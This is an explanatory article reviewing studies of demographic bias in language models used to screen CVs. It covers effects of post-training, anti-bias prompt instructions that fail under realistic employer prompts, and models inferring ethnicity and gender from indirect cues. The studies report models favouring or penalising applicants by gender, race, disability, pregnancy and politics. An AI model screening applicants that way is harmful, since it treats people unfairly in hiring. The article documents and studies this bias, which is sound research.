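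The two CVs in a pair came from different candidates, so they differed in qualifications as well as demographics. The researchers separated these influences with a regression, a statistical model that estimates the effect of each difference while holding the others constant:

log[P(A) / P(B)] = β₁ΔF + β₂ΔB + β₃ΔD + effects of qualifications and order

P(A) and P(B) are the probabilities that the model chooses candidate A or B. ΔF is 1 if only A is a woman, −1 if only B is, and 0 if both have the same gender. ΔB and ΔD work the same way for Black and disabled candidates. If the candidates are otherwise equal, the ratio of the two probabilities is *e* to the power of β. The last column of the table shows what this ratio means for a choice between two equally qualified candidates.

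| Comparison, post-trained models | β | Ratio | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman against man | 0.119 | 1.13 | 53.0% |
| Black against White | 0.079 | 1.08 | 52.0% |
| Disabled against non-disabled | −0.066 | 0.94 | 48.3% |

Post-trained models selected women 13% more often than equally qualified men, Black candidates 8% more often than White ones, and disabled candidates 6% less often than non-disabled ones. A 2023 meta-analysis co-written by Lippens found that human employers gave disabled applicants 41% fewer positive responses. That figure is not directly comparable with the models' 6%, because the models had to choose exactly one of two candidates, while an employer can invite everyone or no one.

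Wang and colleagues compare the effects to those of six months to a year of additional education. The effects look smaller when compared with work experience, because the models gave a year of experience more than four times the weight of a year of education. By the same estimates, about seven weeks of additional experience could offset the penalty for a disabled candidate.

Every post-trained model favoured women, and all but two favoured Black candidates. The 6% penalty for disability, however, is an average across models, some of which favoured disabled candidates, so an employer cannot infer from it how a particular model treats disabled applicants.

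The disability penalty was larger in occupations where disabled workers are more common. The estimates imply that models selected disabled candidates about 4% less often in the occupations with the lowest share of disabled workers and about 9% less often in those with the highest. The Bocconi study found the opposite pattern for gender, as models scored women higher in occupations where more women work.

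The penalty also depended on the rest of the CV. Among candidates with no work experience, whose CVs therefore gave no evidence of general skills, models selected disabled candidates 11% less often than non-disabled ones, compared with 7% among candidates with experience. Stronger general skills reduced the penalty, and the estimates imply that it roughly disappears for candidates whose skills are one standard deviation above average. Wang and colleagues compare both patterns to statistical discrimination by human employers.

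Combining attributes had no significant effect beyond their separate effects. A disabled Black woman would have about 14% higher odds of selection than an equally qualified White man without a disability, because the advantages for Black and female candidates together outweigh the disability penalty. Phutane and colleagues found more stereotyped language when disabled candidates were also women or belonged to a marginalised caste. More stereotyping in a conversation may therefore not mean a lower chance of selection, although the two studies used different models and tasks.

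### What post-training changed

Gao and colleagues suspected that post-training had shifted models' racial preferences, but could only compare finished models. Wang and colleagues compared ten post-trained models from Meta, Alibaba and the Allen Institute for AI with their pre-trained versions. Two of the ten share one pre-trained version, and Llama 3.3 70B is paired with the pre-trained Llama 3.1 70B. The two models in each pair have the same architecture, which makes it safer to attribute differences between them to post-training.

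They report that post-training amplified the advantage for women by 396%, the advantage for Black candidates by 413% and the penalty for disabled candidates by 152%. Each percentage is the change in β divided by its starting value. For disability, β started at −0.0345 and moved by a further −0.0526:

0.0526 / 0.0345 ≈ 1.52, or 152%

The starting effects were so small that large percentages correspond to modest changes. The table converts them into shares of choices between equally qualified candidates. The last two columns express each advantage or penalty as the number of weeks of work experience that would influence the model's choice as much.

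| Group | Share before | Share after | Weeks before | Weeks after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 50.6% | 53.2% | 14.1 | 16.4 |
| Black candidates | 50.5% | 52.4% | 10.4 | 12.5 |
| Disabled candidates | 49.1% | 47.8% | 19.1 | 11.3 |

The results in weeks differ from the results in percentages because post-training also made the models give far more weight to qualifications. The pre-trained models chose almost at random, and neither qualifications nor demographics predicted their choices well. Post-training raised the weight of every qualification by between 235% and 352%. The weights of gender and race grew slightly more than that. The weight of disability grew less, so disability mattered less relative to qualifications after post-training than before.

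Which comparison is more useful depends on the question. Between two equally qualified candidates, post-training made disability a bigger disadvantage. But much of the increase may come from the models choosing less randomly, which would strengthen any preference they already had. That cannot explain why the models favoured women and Black candidates but not disabled ones. The pre-trained models already leaned slightly in those directions.

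Post-training also led models to give all three groups more credit for their qualifications. At average qualifications, this raised the log-odds by 0.140 for women, 0.061 for Black candidates and 0.037 for disabled candidates. For disabled candidates, a direct penalty of about 0.09 outweighed the gain, but that estimate is imprecise.

The ten pairs include no models from OpenAI or Google, which do not release the pre-trained versions of the models behind their chat products. Whether post-training had the same effect on ChatGPT can only be inferred.

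### Disability in the training data

To explain the difference between the groups, Wang and colleagues looked at the data used to post-train the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3, the only model family in their study with fully open training data. They used language models to classify 110,295 conversations about safety, out of about 2.2 million training examples, and checked samples by hand.

Disability came up in 4.6% of these conversations, race in 5.1% and gender in 5.8%. The gaps were larger in conversations about how people in the group are or should be treated, where disability appeared 33% less often than race and 22% less often than gender. Conversations arguing for the group's equal standing were 40% less common for disability than for race and 34% less common than for gender. Training on this data would give a model fewer examples of objections to prejudice against disabled people.

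This explanation is plausible, but it rests on a correlation across only three groups. Conversations about race were more common than those about gender in both of the narrower categories, yet post-training raised women's chances more than Black candidates' across the ten pairs. Training a model on more conversations about disability would have tested the explanation directly, but the researchers did not do this.

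They also examined Olmo's activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it reads and writes. They changed one candidate's label, for example from non-disabled to disabled, and measured how far this moved the activations towards choosing that candidate. In the final layer of the 32-billion-parameter model, post-training changed this effect by +0.440 for race, +0.267 for gender and −0.083 for disability. Because the measure in that layer is close to the model's answer itself, it confirms that post-training changed how the model responds to the labels but doesn't explain why.

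### Equal treatment and accommodation

Wang and colleagues suggest that the law's different approach to disability may also contribute. The usual standard for race and gender is equal treatment, which a model meets if matched CVs get the same result. Equal treatment is sometimes not enough for disability, because the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 also requires reasonable accommodation, so an employer may have to change its practices to let a disabled person take part.

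A disadvantage can come from how an employer sets up the job or the application process, as well as from the impairment. Suppose an advertisement for an office job asks for a driving licence, and a model deducts ten points from every applicant without one. It treats a blind applicant exactly like a sighted applicant who never learned to drive. But if the job involves little travel and the employer could pay for taxis, the blind applicant has lost points for lacking a licence that the job need not require. To avoid this, the evaluator has to consider the disability and ask whether the requirement is necessary.

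The ACLU (2026), a US civil liberties organisation, raised a similar issue in a complaint about Emotify, a hiring test that asks applicants to match facial expressions to emotions and does not appear to use a language model. According to the complaint, the test closely resembles diagnostic tests for autism and may screen out autistic people who could do the job. Every applicant already takes the same test, so treating everyone identically would not solve the problem.

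Applicants may want an employer to know about a disability. In *Access to employment*, a study of hiring in the United Kingdom, many autistic and otherwise neurodivergent participants considered disclosure desirable, often because they needed adjustments during recruitment. Some also feared that employers would use a diagnosis as an excuse to reject them. If a model leaves the disclosure out of its summary, recruiters cannot use it against the applicant, but they also will not know to offer adjustments.

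An employer should ignore an applicant's disability when judging whether they are qualified, except where a requirement itself creates a barrier. The employer does need to know what adjustments would help when arranging an interview or planning how the person would work. When judging applicants, the models in Kamruzzaman and Kim's experiment treated a possible need for accommodation as a reason to choose someone else. Human employers may do the same. Wang and colleagues cite studies in which the Americans with Disabilities Act did not improve disabled people's employment, or even reduced it, partly because employers expected accommodation to be expensive.

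## What happened when models were told not to discriminate

Telling models not to discriminate removed much of the measured bias in some early tests, which used short written scenarios and CVs that mentioned a pregnancy. In later tests, with prompts closer to what an employer might write, models given anti-bias instructions still favoured one group by up to 15 percentage points.

### Written scenarios

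An early success came from Anthropic researchers in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023). They asked Claude 2 to answer yes-or-no questions about 70 decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, issue a visa or grant parole. Only two of the 70 were about job offers. Each question described a person, stating their age and either stating or hinting at their race and gender.

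They measured bias with a discrimination score, which compares the model's probability of answering yes for two people who differ only in a demographic attribute:

score = log[*p*₁ / (1 − *p*₁)] − log[*p*₀ / (1 − *p*₀)]

Here *p*₀ is the probability of a yes for a 60-year-old White man and *p*₁ is the probability for the other person. A score of zero means equal treatment. If the White man has a 50% chance of a yes, a score of 1 means the other person has a 73% chance.

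Without an instruction, Claude 2 favoured women, non-binary people and racial minorities and disfavoured people over 60, so an instruction had to correct biases in both directions. The simplest one the researchers tried told the model it was "really important" that demographic characteristics not influence the decision, and other versions repeated "really" two or four times. A longer version prohibited discrimination for or against disadvantaged groups and warned of "negative legal ramifications for us". Another explained that the profile included protected characteristics only because of a "technical quirk in our system", and asked the model to decide as if the profile didn't include them.

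The last two worked especially well. With either one, the average score across seven demographic comparisons was about 0.15, which would raise a 50% chance to about 54%. Tamkin and colleagues give the scores for prompts without an instruction only in charts, but they describe the reduction as significant.

A model could also score zero by giving everyone the same answer, which would make it useless. To rule this out, the researchers compared the model's answers with and without each instruction. For the two instructions above, the correlation was about 0.92, so the model still distinguished strong cases from weak ones much as before.

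Claude 2's bias also depended on how the researchers wrote up a case, even though the writing style had nothing to do with discrimination. An emotional description increased the bias, and a formal list of facts reduced it. The scores varied about as much between these styles as between the instructions.

### Pregnancy, parental leave and politics on CVs

*Are Emily and Greg Still More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (Veldanda, Grob and colleagues, 2023) tested such an instruction on 334 real, anonymised CVs from people in information technology, teaching and construction. The researchers added names to the CVs and asked models whether each one suited a given job category. Some versions also mentioned a pregnancy, two years of parental leave or volunteer work for a political party.

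They then repeated the test on Google's Bard and an early version of Claude with an equal-opportunity statement in the prompt, but they do not give its wording. The table shows Claude's gaps in percentage points, without and with the statement. It counts only CVs that suited the job category, so each gap is a difference in how often Claude correctly accepted them.

| Difference between the CVs | IT | Teaching | Construction |
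|---|---|---|---|
| Pregnancy | 27.9 → 2.1 | 30.4 → 5.4 | 44.6 → 4.0 |
| Maternity leave | 5.8 → 3.3 | 6.4 → 2.0 | 15.2 → 14.3 |
| Political party | 47.1 → 48.3 | 38.7 → 39.7 | 33.9 → 34.4 |
| Race | 1.3 → 0.0 | 1.5 → 1.5 | 0.5 → 2.7 |
| Gender | 0.4 → 0.0 | 2.5 → 2.5 | 2.2 → 2.7 |

The statement nearly closed the pregnancy gap but had no effect on the preference for Democrats over Republicans. One possible reason is that equal-opportunity statements usually list legally protected characteristics, and US federal law does not protect private-sector applicants from discrimination over their politics.

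The results for maternity leave are worse than the table suggests. The gap in Claude's overall acceptance rate, which includes unsuitable CVs, grew from 20 to 32 points for construction jobs after the researchers added the statement. It fell from 18 to 9 points for IT jobs and hardly changed for teaching. The CVs with maternity leave also had a two-year gap in employment, which a model could mark down without treating it as an equal opportunity issue.

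The experiment offers little evidence about whether the statement reduces racial or gender bias, because Claude and Bard showed almost none before the researchers added it. Karvonen and Marks nevertheless cite the experiment as showing that prompting was enough to remove both kinds of bias. Veldanda and colleagues don't report GPT-3.5's results with the statement. Without the statement, mentioning a pregnancy changed GPT-3.5's overall acceptance rate by 23 to 32 points.

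Other changes also reduced Claude's pregnancy gap. Moving the note about the pregnancy elsewhere in the CV cut the gap from 28–45 points to 11–28 points. When Claude judged its own summaries instead of the full CVs, the only significant gap left was for pregnant applicants to teaching jobs, even though most of the summaries still mentioned the pregnancy.

### A customised GPT for disability

Glazko and colleagues tried a broader instruction. In their main experiment, GPT-4 usually ranked a CV with four additional disability-related achievements below the same CV without them. They repeated the trials with a version of GPT-4 customised using an OpenAI tool. They call this training, but it gave the model standing instructions without changing the model itself.

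They asked for a version that would avoid ableist bias, apply the principles of disability justice and show a commitment to diversity, equity and inclusion. Disability justice is a movement that treats the exclusion of disabled people as connected to other forms of oppression. The tool turned these requests into a paragraph of instructions that told the model to be "aware of the underrepresentation of disabled people in the workforce" and to review CVs while "advocating for equitable and inclusive hiring practices".

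| Disability mentioned | Longer CV first, standard GPT-4 | Longer CV first, customised version |
|---|---|---|
| Autism | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Deafness | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Depression | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Cerebral palsy | 2 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Blindness | 5 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| "Disability" only | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Total | 15 of 60 | 37 of 60 |

The overall improvement is statistically significant. Among the individual conditions, only the gains for deafness and the general "disability" condition are significant, and only the gain for deafness would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for six comparisons. The gains for autism, cerebral palsy and blindness could be due to chance.

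The customised version still ranked the longer CV second in 23 of 60 trials, and its comments repeated some of the earlier reasoning. One described a focus on disability justice as an advantage for diversity but added that the candidate might be "less experienced in other areas of research".

### Removing a bias or adding a counterweight

An instruction can reduce a measured gap by making the model disregard the attribute, or by making it favour the disadvantaged group enough to offset the original bias. Tamkin and colleagues asked the model to disregard the attribute by prohibiting discrimination in either direction. The customised GPT's instructions could have had either effect, since they told the model both to avoid assumptions and to keep in mind that disabled people are underrepresented.

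The distinction matters when the original bias varies. If a model deducts five points from autistic applicants and none from blind ones, an instruction that adds five points for any disability would remove the first bias but give blind applicants an unearned advantage. Wang and colleagues found that some models already favoured disabled candidates, and most of the recent models that Gao and colleagues tested slightly favoured women and Black applicants. With those models, an instruction that adds points for these groups would widen the gap.

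The disability experiment cannot show whether the model ignored disability or favoured it, because the longer CV was the stronger one and should have won either way. To find out, researchers could give the disability-related achievements to the weaker of two applicants. A model that ignored disability would still rank that applicant second, while one that favoured it might not.

### From simple prompts to realistic ones

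Karvonen and Marks tested whether anti-bias instructions still work when the prompt contains details an employer might add. They gave the models IT CVs from the same collection Veldanda and colleagues used, with names and pronouns that suggested race and gender, and asked whether to interview each applicant.

The simple prompt contained little besides the task, an anti-bias instruction and the CV. For the realistic version, the researchers named Meta as the employer, gave three possible locations, and pasted in a long description of the company's culture from its careers page. They also tried asking for one or two sentences of reasoning before the answer, and then added a rule to accept only applicants in roughly the top 10%.

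The table averages the results over four different anti-bias instructions. Positive numbers are percentage points in favour of Black applicants or women.

| Prompt | Claude, race | Claude, gender | Gemini 2.5 Flash, race | Gemini 2.5 Flash, gender | GPT-4o, race | GPT-4o, gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 3.8 |
| Company details | 8.9 | 4.9 | 8.4 | 2.6 | 6.6 | 6.1 |
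| Company details and reasoning | 2.4 | −0.2 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Company details, reasoning and top-10% rule | 7.8 | 3.3 | 7.3 | 7.7 | 4.6 | 7.8 |

The first two rows for Claude come from Claude 4 Sonnet and the last two from the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because the newer model rejected nearly everyone under the top-10% rule. Claude's smaller gap in the third row could therefore reflect the change of model as well as the reasoning.

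With the simple prompt, most gaps were close to zero, although GPT-4o already favoured women by almost four points. Adding company details raised the racial gap to between 6.6 and 8.9 points. Four smaller open models varied more. Mistral Small 24B's racial gap rose from about 2 to nearly 12 points, while Gemma-2 27B's reached only about 2.

Karvonen and Marks conclude that the instructions worked with simple prompts and failed with realistic ones. The failure with realistic prompts is well supported, since the gaps were there despite the instructions. But every prompt contained an instruction, so the experiment cannot show that the instructions caused the small gaps with simple prompts. Those gaps might have been just as small without an instruction, as they were for race and gender in Veldanda and colleagues' test. The experiment also cannot show whether the instructions reduced the gaps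 with realistic prompts, widened them or had no effect.

### Why the gaps rose and fell

The gaps were largest when the models were strict. With the simple prompt, the three models accepted 75% to 84% of applicants on average. Company details lowered this to 49% to 68%, reasoning raised it to 80% to 87%, and the top-10% rule lowered it again to 20% to 62%. A lenient model makes fewer borderline decisions that a name could change, so adding company details may have partly exposed a bias that was hidden with the simple prompt.

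Measuring the gap in log-odds, as Tamkin and colleagues did for their discrimination score, helps correct for this. On that scale, GPT-4o's racial gap grew from about 0.06 with the simple prompt to 0.27 with company details, and Claude 4 Sonnet's grew from 0.09 to 0.41, so stricter decisions alone probably do not explain the increase.

With reasoning, Gemini's racial gap almost disappeared, but GPT-4o still favoured Black applicants and women by 3.8 points each. When the researchers added the top-10% rule, Gemini's gaps returned, and its gender gap was larger than it had been with company details alone. The researchers found no mention of race or gender in the reasoning they checked, so it did not reveal the bias.

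Under the top-10% rule, some of the gaps would have greatly affected applicants. With one of the four anti-bias instructions, GPT-4o accepted 12.6% of women and 6.3% of men. It also accepted 12.6% of Black applicants and 6.3% of White applicants. Both ratios are 0.5, far below the four-fifths threshold. Each is based on only 28 acceptances against 14, so the exact figure is uncertain, but an employer who interviews one applicant in ten would be similarly selective.

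### No wording worked best everywhere

The first of the four instructions was a short reminder that "it's illegal to discriminate against applicants based on gender, race, or pregnancy". The second, adapted from Tamkin and colleagues, prohibited discrimination in either direction. The third told the model to check its assessment for "hidden assumptions" and for requirements that might exclude protected groups unnecessarily. The fourth was a three-paragraph statement of principles, which warned that favouring any race "risks replacing one kind of bias with another".

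The table shows the racial gap with company details and no reasoning, again in points in favour of Black applicants.

| Instruction | Claude 4 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal reminder | 11.3 | 6.2 | 1.3 |
| No discrimination in either direction | 7.1 | 10.8 | 7.1 |
| Check for hidden assumptions | 7.5 | 5.4 | 9.6 |
| Statement of principles | 9.6 | 11.3 | 8.3 |

The legal reminder had the best result with GPT-4o and the worst with Claude. It was not a safe choice even with GPT-4o, which favoured women by 7.9 points when given the reminder. Each percentage comes from 240 CV versions, so differences of a few points between instructions may be due to chance.

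The second and fourth instructions explicitly told the models not to favour disadvantaged groups, but under each, all three models still favoured Black applicants by at least seven points. So the favouritism did not occur merely because the instructions failed to forbid it.

### Removing the diversity language

Meta's careers page described efforts to include people from different backgrounds, which could have encouraged the models to favour minorities. To test this, Karvonen and Marks removed the section on accessibility and engagement, which contained most of this language. The gaps in favour of Black applicants and women stayed about the same.

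This makes diversity language unlikely to be the main cause but does not rule it out, because the shortened text still included company principles such as "Give people a voice" and "Serve everyone". The researchers also found gaps in the same direction with descriptions of General Motors and the software company Palantir, but both descriptions also mentioned diverse perspectives or backgrounds.

The experiment also does not show which of the added details mattered, because the company's name, locations and culture text were all added at once. An employer therefore cannot make a prompt safe by deleting one kind of sentence. Karvonen and Marks reduced bias more consistently by directly changing the activations of open models, but ChatGPT users cannot do this.

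### Newer models

Newer versions have since replaced all three of these commercial models. Some successors show very small gaps in simple tests. For example, GPT-5.4-mini favoured men by 0.11 points in Gao and colleagues' gender test, but the prompt did not describe the company's culture.

GPT-5.4-mini's decisions changed with the applicant's gender more often than its small gap suggests. It accepted only the man in 1,738 of 48,048 pairs and only the woman in 1,684, which together make up 7.1% of pairs. GPT-3.5's decisions differed in only 5.4% of pairs, but its gap was much larger because those decisions more often favoured men. If company details pushed most of GPT-5.4-mini's borderline decisions toward the same gender, a gap of several points could appear even though the simple test found almost none.

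## Whether a model can detect the attribute it is told to ignore

One possible reason anti-bias instructions fail is that models do not notice everything they should disregard. To discount an applicant's ethnicity, a model has to recognise which parts of the CV reveal it. A model told to ignore race might disregard the name Lakisha, but not a college or hobby that it has not connected with race.

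This argument covers only some kinds of bias, because a cue can affect a score in two ways. The model may infer from the cue that the applicant belongs to a group, then apply its associations with that group. If it misses the cue, this kind of bias doesn't arise. The cue may also affect the score directly. Suppose a model's training text mentioned sailing mostly in flattering profiles of bankers, and the model now gives slightly higher scores to applicants who sail. It would favour wealthy applicants without inferring anything about their background, and an instruction to ignore social class might not change that. Failure to detect an attribute matters most when cues affect scores directly.

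### How much bias a missed cue could leave

An invented example shows how partial recognition would limit an instruction. Suppose that names from group A add 4 points to a score and names from group B subtract 4, so equally qualified applicants end up 8 points apart. The prompt tells the model to ignore ethnicity. The model fully cancels the effect of every name it recognises as a sign of ethnicity, and leaves the others alone. It recognises group A's names in 8% of cases and group B's in 98%. If *g* is group A's gain, *l* is group B's loss, and *p* and *q* are the shares of names recognised in A and B:

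remaining gap = *g*(1 − *p*) + *l*(1 − *q*) = 4 × 0.92 + 4 × 0.02 = 3.76 points

The instruction removes just over half of the gap. Nearly all of the remaining gap is group A's bonus, which the instruction does not remove because the model does not treat group A's names as a sign of ethnicity.

The remaining gap depends on whether the bias is a bonus or a penalty. It would be 0.16 points if the whole original gap came from an 8-point penalty on group B, but 7.36 points if it came from an 8-point bonus for group A.

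The two recognition rates resemble those Keita and colleagues measured for White and Black applicants. The point values are invented, as is the assumption that a model cancels whatever it recognises.

### Recognising a group from a single CV

When Lippens showed GPT-3.5 two applicants side by side in a chat, it detected their different ethnic backgrounds and refused to judge them on that basis, but it scored single CVs without refusing. This might suggest that a model needs to see two applicants together to detect ethnicity.

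But the two situations differed in more than the number of CVs. In the chat, Lippens explicitly asked the model to judge by ethnicity, while his scoring prompt did not mention ethnicity. The model may have refused because of that request, not because it was comparing profiles. The chat was also a single exchange about one pair of profiles.

Models can infer ethnicity from a name without seeing another for comparison. *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (Dasanaike, 2026) tested six models on names from voter files in Florida and North Carolina, where voters report their own race. The models were right up to 84.7% of the time, compared with 68.2% for a standard statistical method that combines surnames with places of residence. Auditors usually pick names that strongly suggest one group, so the names in most CV tests should be easier for models to classify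 than those of ordinary voters.

Keita and colleagues ran their recognition check twice, once with the full profile and once with only the title and name. The four models could answer "cannot tell" both times. Each percentage below comes from 336 answers.

| Intended group | Identified from full profile | Identified from name only | "Cannot tell" from full profile | "Cannot tell" from name only |
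|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arab | 100.0% | 93.5% | 0.0% | 5.7% |
| Hispanic | 99.7% | 83.9% | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Asian | 99.1% | 81.2% | 0.6% | 18.8% |
| Black | 98.5% | 45.8% | 0.6% | 52.1% |
| Native American | 48.2% | 42.3% | 46.4% | 45.8% |
| White | 7.7% | 30.4% | 86.9% | 69.3% |

Four of the groups were easy to identify from the full profiles. The Black version, for example, mentioned the National Society of Black Engineers. Names alone were a weaker signal, partly because more than a third of the Black versions had a surname, such as Johnson, that was also on the White list. The models identified gender from the title and name in 99.9% of answers.

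### What "cannot tell" means

A low identification rate can mean that a model cannot infer the group or that it can but does not name it. The results for White applicants suggest that the second sometimes happens. The models identified 30.4% of them from the name but only 7.7% from the full profile, which contained the same name and more information. When the models gave an answer from the name alone, they were right about 99% of the time for White names and 96% for Black names.

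*Who Gets Counted?* (2026) separates the two explanations for why models decline to label some names by separately measuring how often a model gives a label and how often its labels are right. Multiplying these rates gives the share of all names that it labels correctly. The researchers tried four versions of an instruction on 200 names per task, and every version that made models decline less often also made their labels less accurate. At least some refusals therefore reflect real uncertainty.

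Naming a group when asked is also different from finding every cue that reveals it. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, a 2026 study, comes closer to testing whether models can find those cues. Models could send a copy of themselves a version of a case with race and gender left out, so they had to find the details to remove. The GPT and Qwen models removed most of them but often left in gendered pronouns, even though they would answer "female" if asked about "she".

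### Recognising groups without names

Removing names does not necessarily hide an applicant's background. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested this with invented CVs for 100 real job advertisements in Singapore. They left out names and varied only four lines at the end, covering languages, school activities, volunteering and hobbies. These lines suggested one of four ethnic groups (Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian) and one of two genders. A CV meant to suggest a Chinese man might list Mandarin, a robotics club and building computers, while one meant to suggest an Indian woman might list Tamil and classical Indian dance. Each advertisement had five versions for every combination of ethnicity and gender, making 4,000 CVs, plus 100 without the four lines.

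They measured recognition with the F1 score, which combines two rates. Precision is the share of the model's labels that are right, and recall is the share of a group's members that the model finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose 100 CVs belong to Malay applicants, and a model labels 90 CVs as Malay, 81 of them correctly. Its precision is 81/90 (0.90), its recall is 81/100 (0.81), and its F1 score is about 0.85. A perfect score is 1. The figures in this section are averages over the groups.

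The models scored between 0.925 and 0.997 for ethnicity and between 0.911 and 0.980 for gender. The prompt made high scores easier to reach because it described the model as a specialist in classifying people in Singapore, asked for a best guess "based on stereotypes", and allowed the answer "unsure" only if a CV contained no cues. Keita and colleagues used a prompt that gave models more freedom to decline, which may partly explain why they found lower rates for some groups.

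People living in Singapore also recognised the cues. Tan and colleagues showed 32 professionals the four lines one at a time and asked them to guess each applicant's background. With all four lines visible, nobody mistook one ethnic group for another, and the F1 score for gender was 0.96. The gender score must exclude the 22.5% of answers in which people could not determine the gender, because it could not be that high if those answers counted as misses.

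### Which cues gave the group away

Tan and colleagues removed the lines one at a time to find out which ones mattered. The table shows the F1 scores of Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

| Lines left in the CV | Ethnicity | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| Languages, activities, volunteering, hobbies | 0.972 | 0.980 |
| Languages, activities, volunteering | about 0.97–0.99 | 0.861 |
| Languages, activities | about 0.97–0.99 | 0.774 |
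| Languages | about 0.97–0.99 | 0.474 |
| None | 0.130 | 0.472 |

The model could infer ethnicity from languages alone, but they gave no information about gender. It inferred gender by combining several weaker cues, and each additional line helped.

Deleting the languages from a CV would not reliably hide an applicant's ethnicity. In their tests on models, Tan and colleagues always removed languages after every other cue, so no model judged a CV with activities and hobbies but no languages. Chen and Xiao point out this gap and address it with their own Australian CVs, which all had the same language line, "English (Professional proficiency)". Nine open models still identified the intended background from the applicants' activities and interests in 75.7% of cases on average.

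An employer can automatically delete the résumé line that lists an applicant's languages, but a sentence about community work may contain evidence of both ethnicity and skill. A person or program would have to rewrite that sentence to hide the ethnicity and keep the skill.

### Whether the hidden groups got different results

Tan and colleagues then had 18 models compare each CV with the version that lacked the four lines. The models could declare a tie, and they received each pair in both orders. A win counted as 1 and a tie as 0.5, so a model unaffected by the added lines would average 50%. The table shows the average for each ethnic group by type of occupation.

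| Occupations | Chinese | Caucasian | Malay | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly male | 59.2% | 58.1% | 56.2% | 55.6% |
| Mostly female | 63.8% | 61.2% | 60.3% | 60.3% |
| Mixed | 64.8% | 60.8% | 59.3% | 58.0% |

Every group scored above 50%, so the models generally preferred a CV with extra information. But they gave Chinese applicants the largest advantage and Indian applicants the smallest or joint smallest in all three types of occupation. The models ranked the eight combinations of ethnicity and gender in a broadly similar order, with Chinese men most often at the top.

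When the models scored each CV separately on a scale of 1 to 100, Tan and colleagues counted how often each group reached the highest score given to any CV for that job. The rates for the best and worst groups differed by 6.3 percentage points on average. Chance alone would produce some gap with eight groups, but the groups at the top and bottom were much the same across models, and men ranked above women in all four ethnic groups.

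The models all saw the same five sets of cues for each group, so they may have agreed because they were responding to the cues themselves rather than to ethnicity. Membership in a robotics club, for example, could help an applicant of any ethnicity get a technical job.

To reduce this problem, Tan and colleagues repeated the comparison with CVs that differed only in the languages listed, using 98 jobs that did not explicitly require a particular language. The Chinese versions won most often in all four models. The gap between the best and worst groups ranged from 0.8 points for a Mistral model to 13.3 points for GPT-5 mini. The number of languages cannot explain why Chinese applicants did better than Caucasian ones, since the Caucasian versions listed three languages and most of the Chinese versions listed two. But Mandarin is useful in many Singapore workplaces even when an advertisement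 does not ask for it, so this test does not fully separate ethnicity from skill either.

A model's ability to identify an applicant's group does not show how much it discriminates, because recognition does not always lead to different treatment. In Chen and Xiao's test, the models' suitability scores for minority and Anglo applicants showed no common difference as large as 0.13 points out of 100. The two studies used different models, countries and cues, any of which may explain the contrast in their results.

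### Asking for a rationale

Tan and colleagues ran every test with and without a request for two or three sentences of explanation before the verdict or score, which might help if models overlook cues because they answer too quickly. The average gap between the best and worst groups was larger with the request, rising from 6.5 to 7.2 points in direct comparisons and from 6.3 to 7.2 in the scoring test.

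These increases are too uncertain to show that explanations make bias worse. In direct comparisons, the gap shrank in nine of the 18 models and grew in the other nine. In the scoring test, it shrank in eight and grew in ten. It is safer to conclude that asking for a short rationale does not reliably reduce bias.

None of these prompts instructed the models to ignore ethnicity or gender, so the experiment does not test an anti-bias instruction. In the closest test, the prompt for four smaller models included the sentence "Identical candidates should receive identical scores." The average gap fell only from 6.7 to 6.1 points. A model could follow that instruction and still score the CVs differently, because their last four lines differed.

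### A college as a sign of race

Karvonen and Marks tested a less obvious cue with anti-bias instructions in place. They added one line to CVs that had no identifying details, saying that the applicant was an active member of a college's alumni technology network. The college was either historically Black (Howard University or Morehouse College) or historically majority-White (Georgetown University or Emory University). The prompt also described Meta's company culture.

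Open models from the Gemma and Mistral families favoured applicants from the historically Black colleges. The largest gap across this test and a separate one with names was 7.6 points. That figure is an average over the four instructions, only one of which warned against assumptions "based on names, affiliations, or identity signals", so it does not show whether the warning helped.

The models might have been responding to something else about the colleges, such as their prestige or location, so Karvonen and Marks paired colleges in the same city, Washington or Atlanta, whose academic standing they considered broadly comparable. The models' activations provide stronger evidence. Using separate texts about invented people, Karvonen and Marks had found a pattern in them that distinguished Black from White people. When they neutralised this pattern, the preference for the historically Black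 colleges shrank to a low level.

The models had therefore connected the colleges with race, at least internally. This counts against the idea that the instructions failed because the cue was too subtle to detect. A model might still be unable to report such a connection when asked directly, even if the connection influences its activations.

### Cues that a model classifies as something else

A model can detect a line in a CV and still misclassify its subject. In Glazko and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 often treated disability-related items as diversity work, although only one of the four items concerned diversity. In the deafness condition, it described the applicant's research as having "an additional focus on working with deaf students", which the CV did not mention.

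The detection argument is strongest when a model classifies a disability-related award as advocacy, because it can then obey an instruction to ignore disability and still mark the applicant down for a narrow focus. GPT-4 mentioned disability repeatedly, so it had clearly detected the connection. It may not have recognised that penalising the award for being off-topic amounts to penalising a disabled applicant for disclosing a disability. Telling the model how to treat such items, for example by counting a leadership award as leadership whatever its subject, might work better than only forbidding discrimination. However, GPT-4's comments came after its rankings and may not reflect their cause.

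Other cues are so subtle that neither a recruiter nor a model would be likely to list them. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) had several models write German CVs from 30 anonymous profiles, each combined with 40 male or female names that were typically German or Turkish. The researchers then deleted the names, neutralised gendered job titles, and trained a simple program to predict gender from the remaining words. It was right 82.5% of the time for CVs written by GPT-4o-mini and 87.7% for those by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, compared with 50% for random guessing. It did little better than chance at predicting ethnicity.

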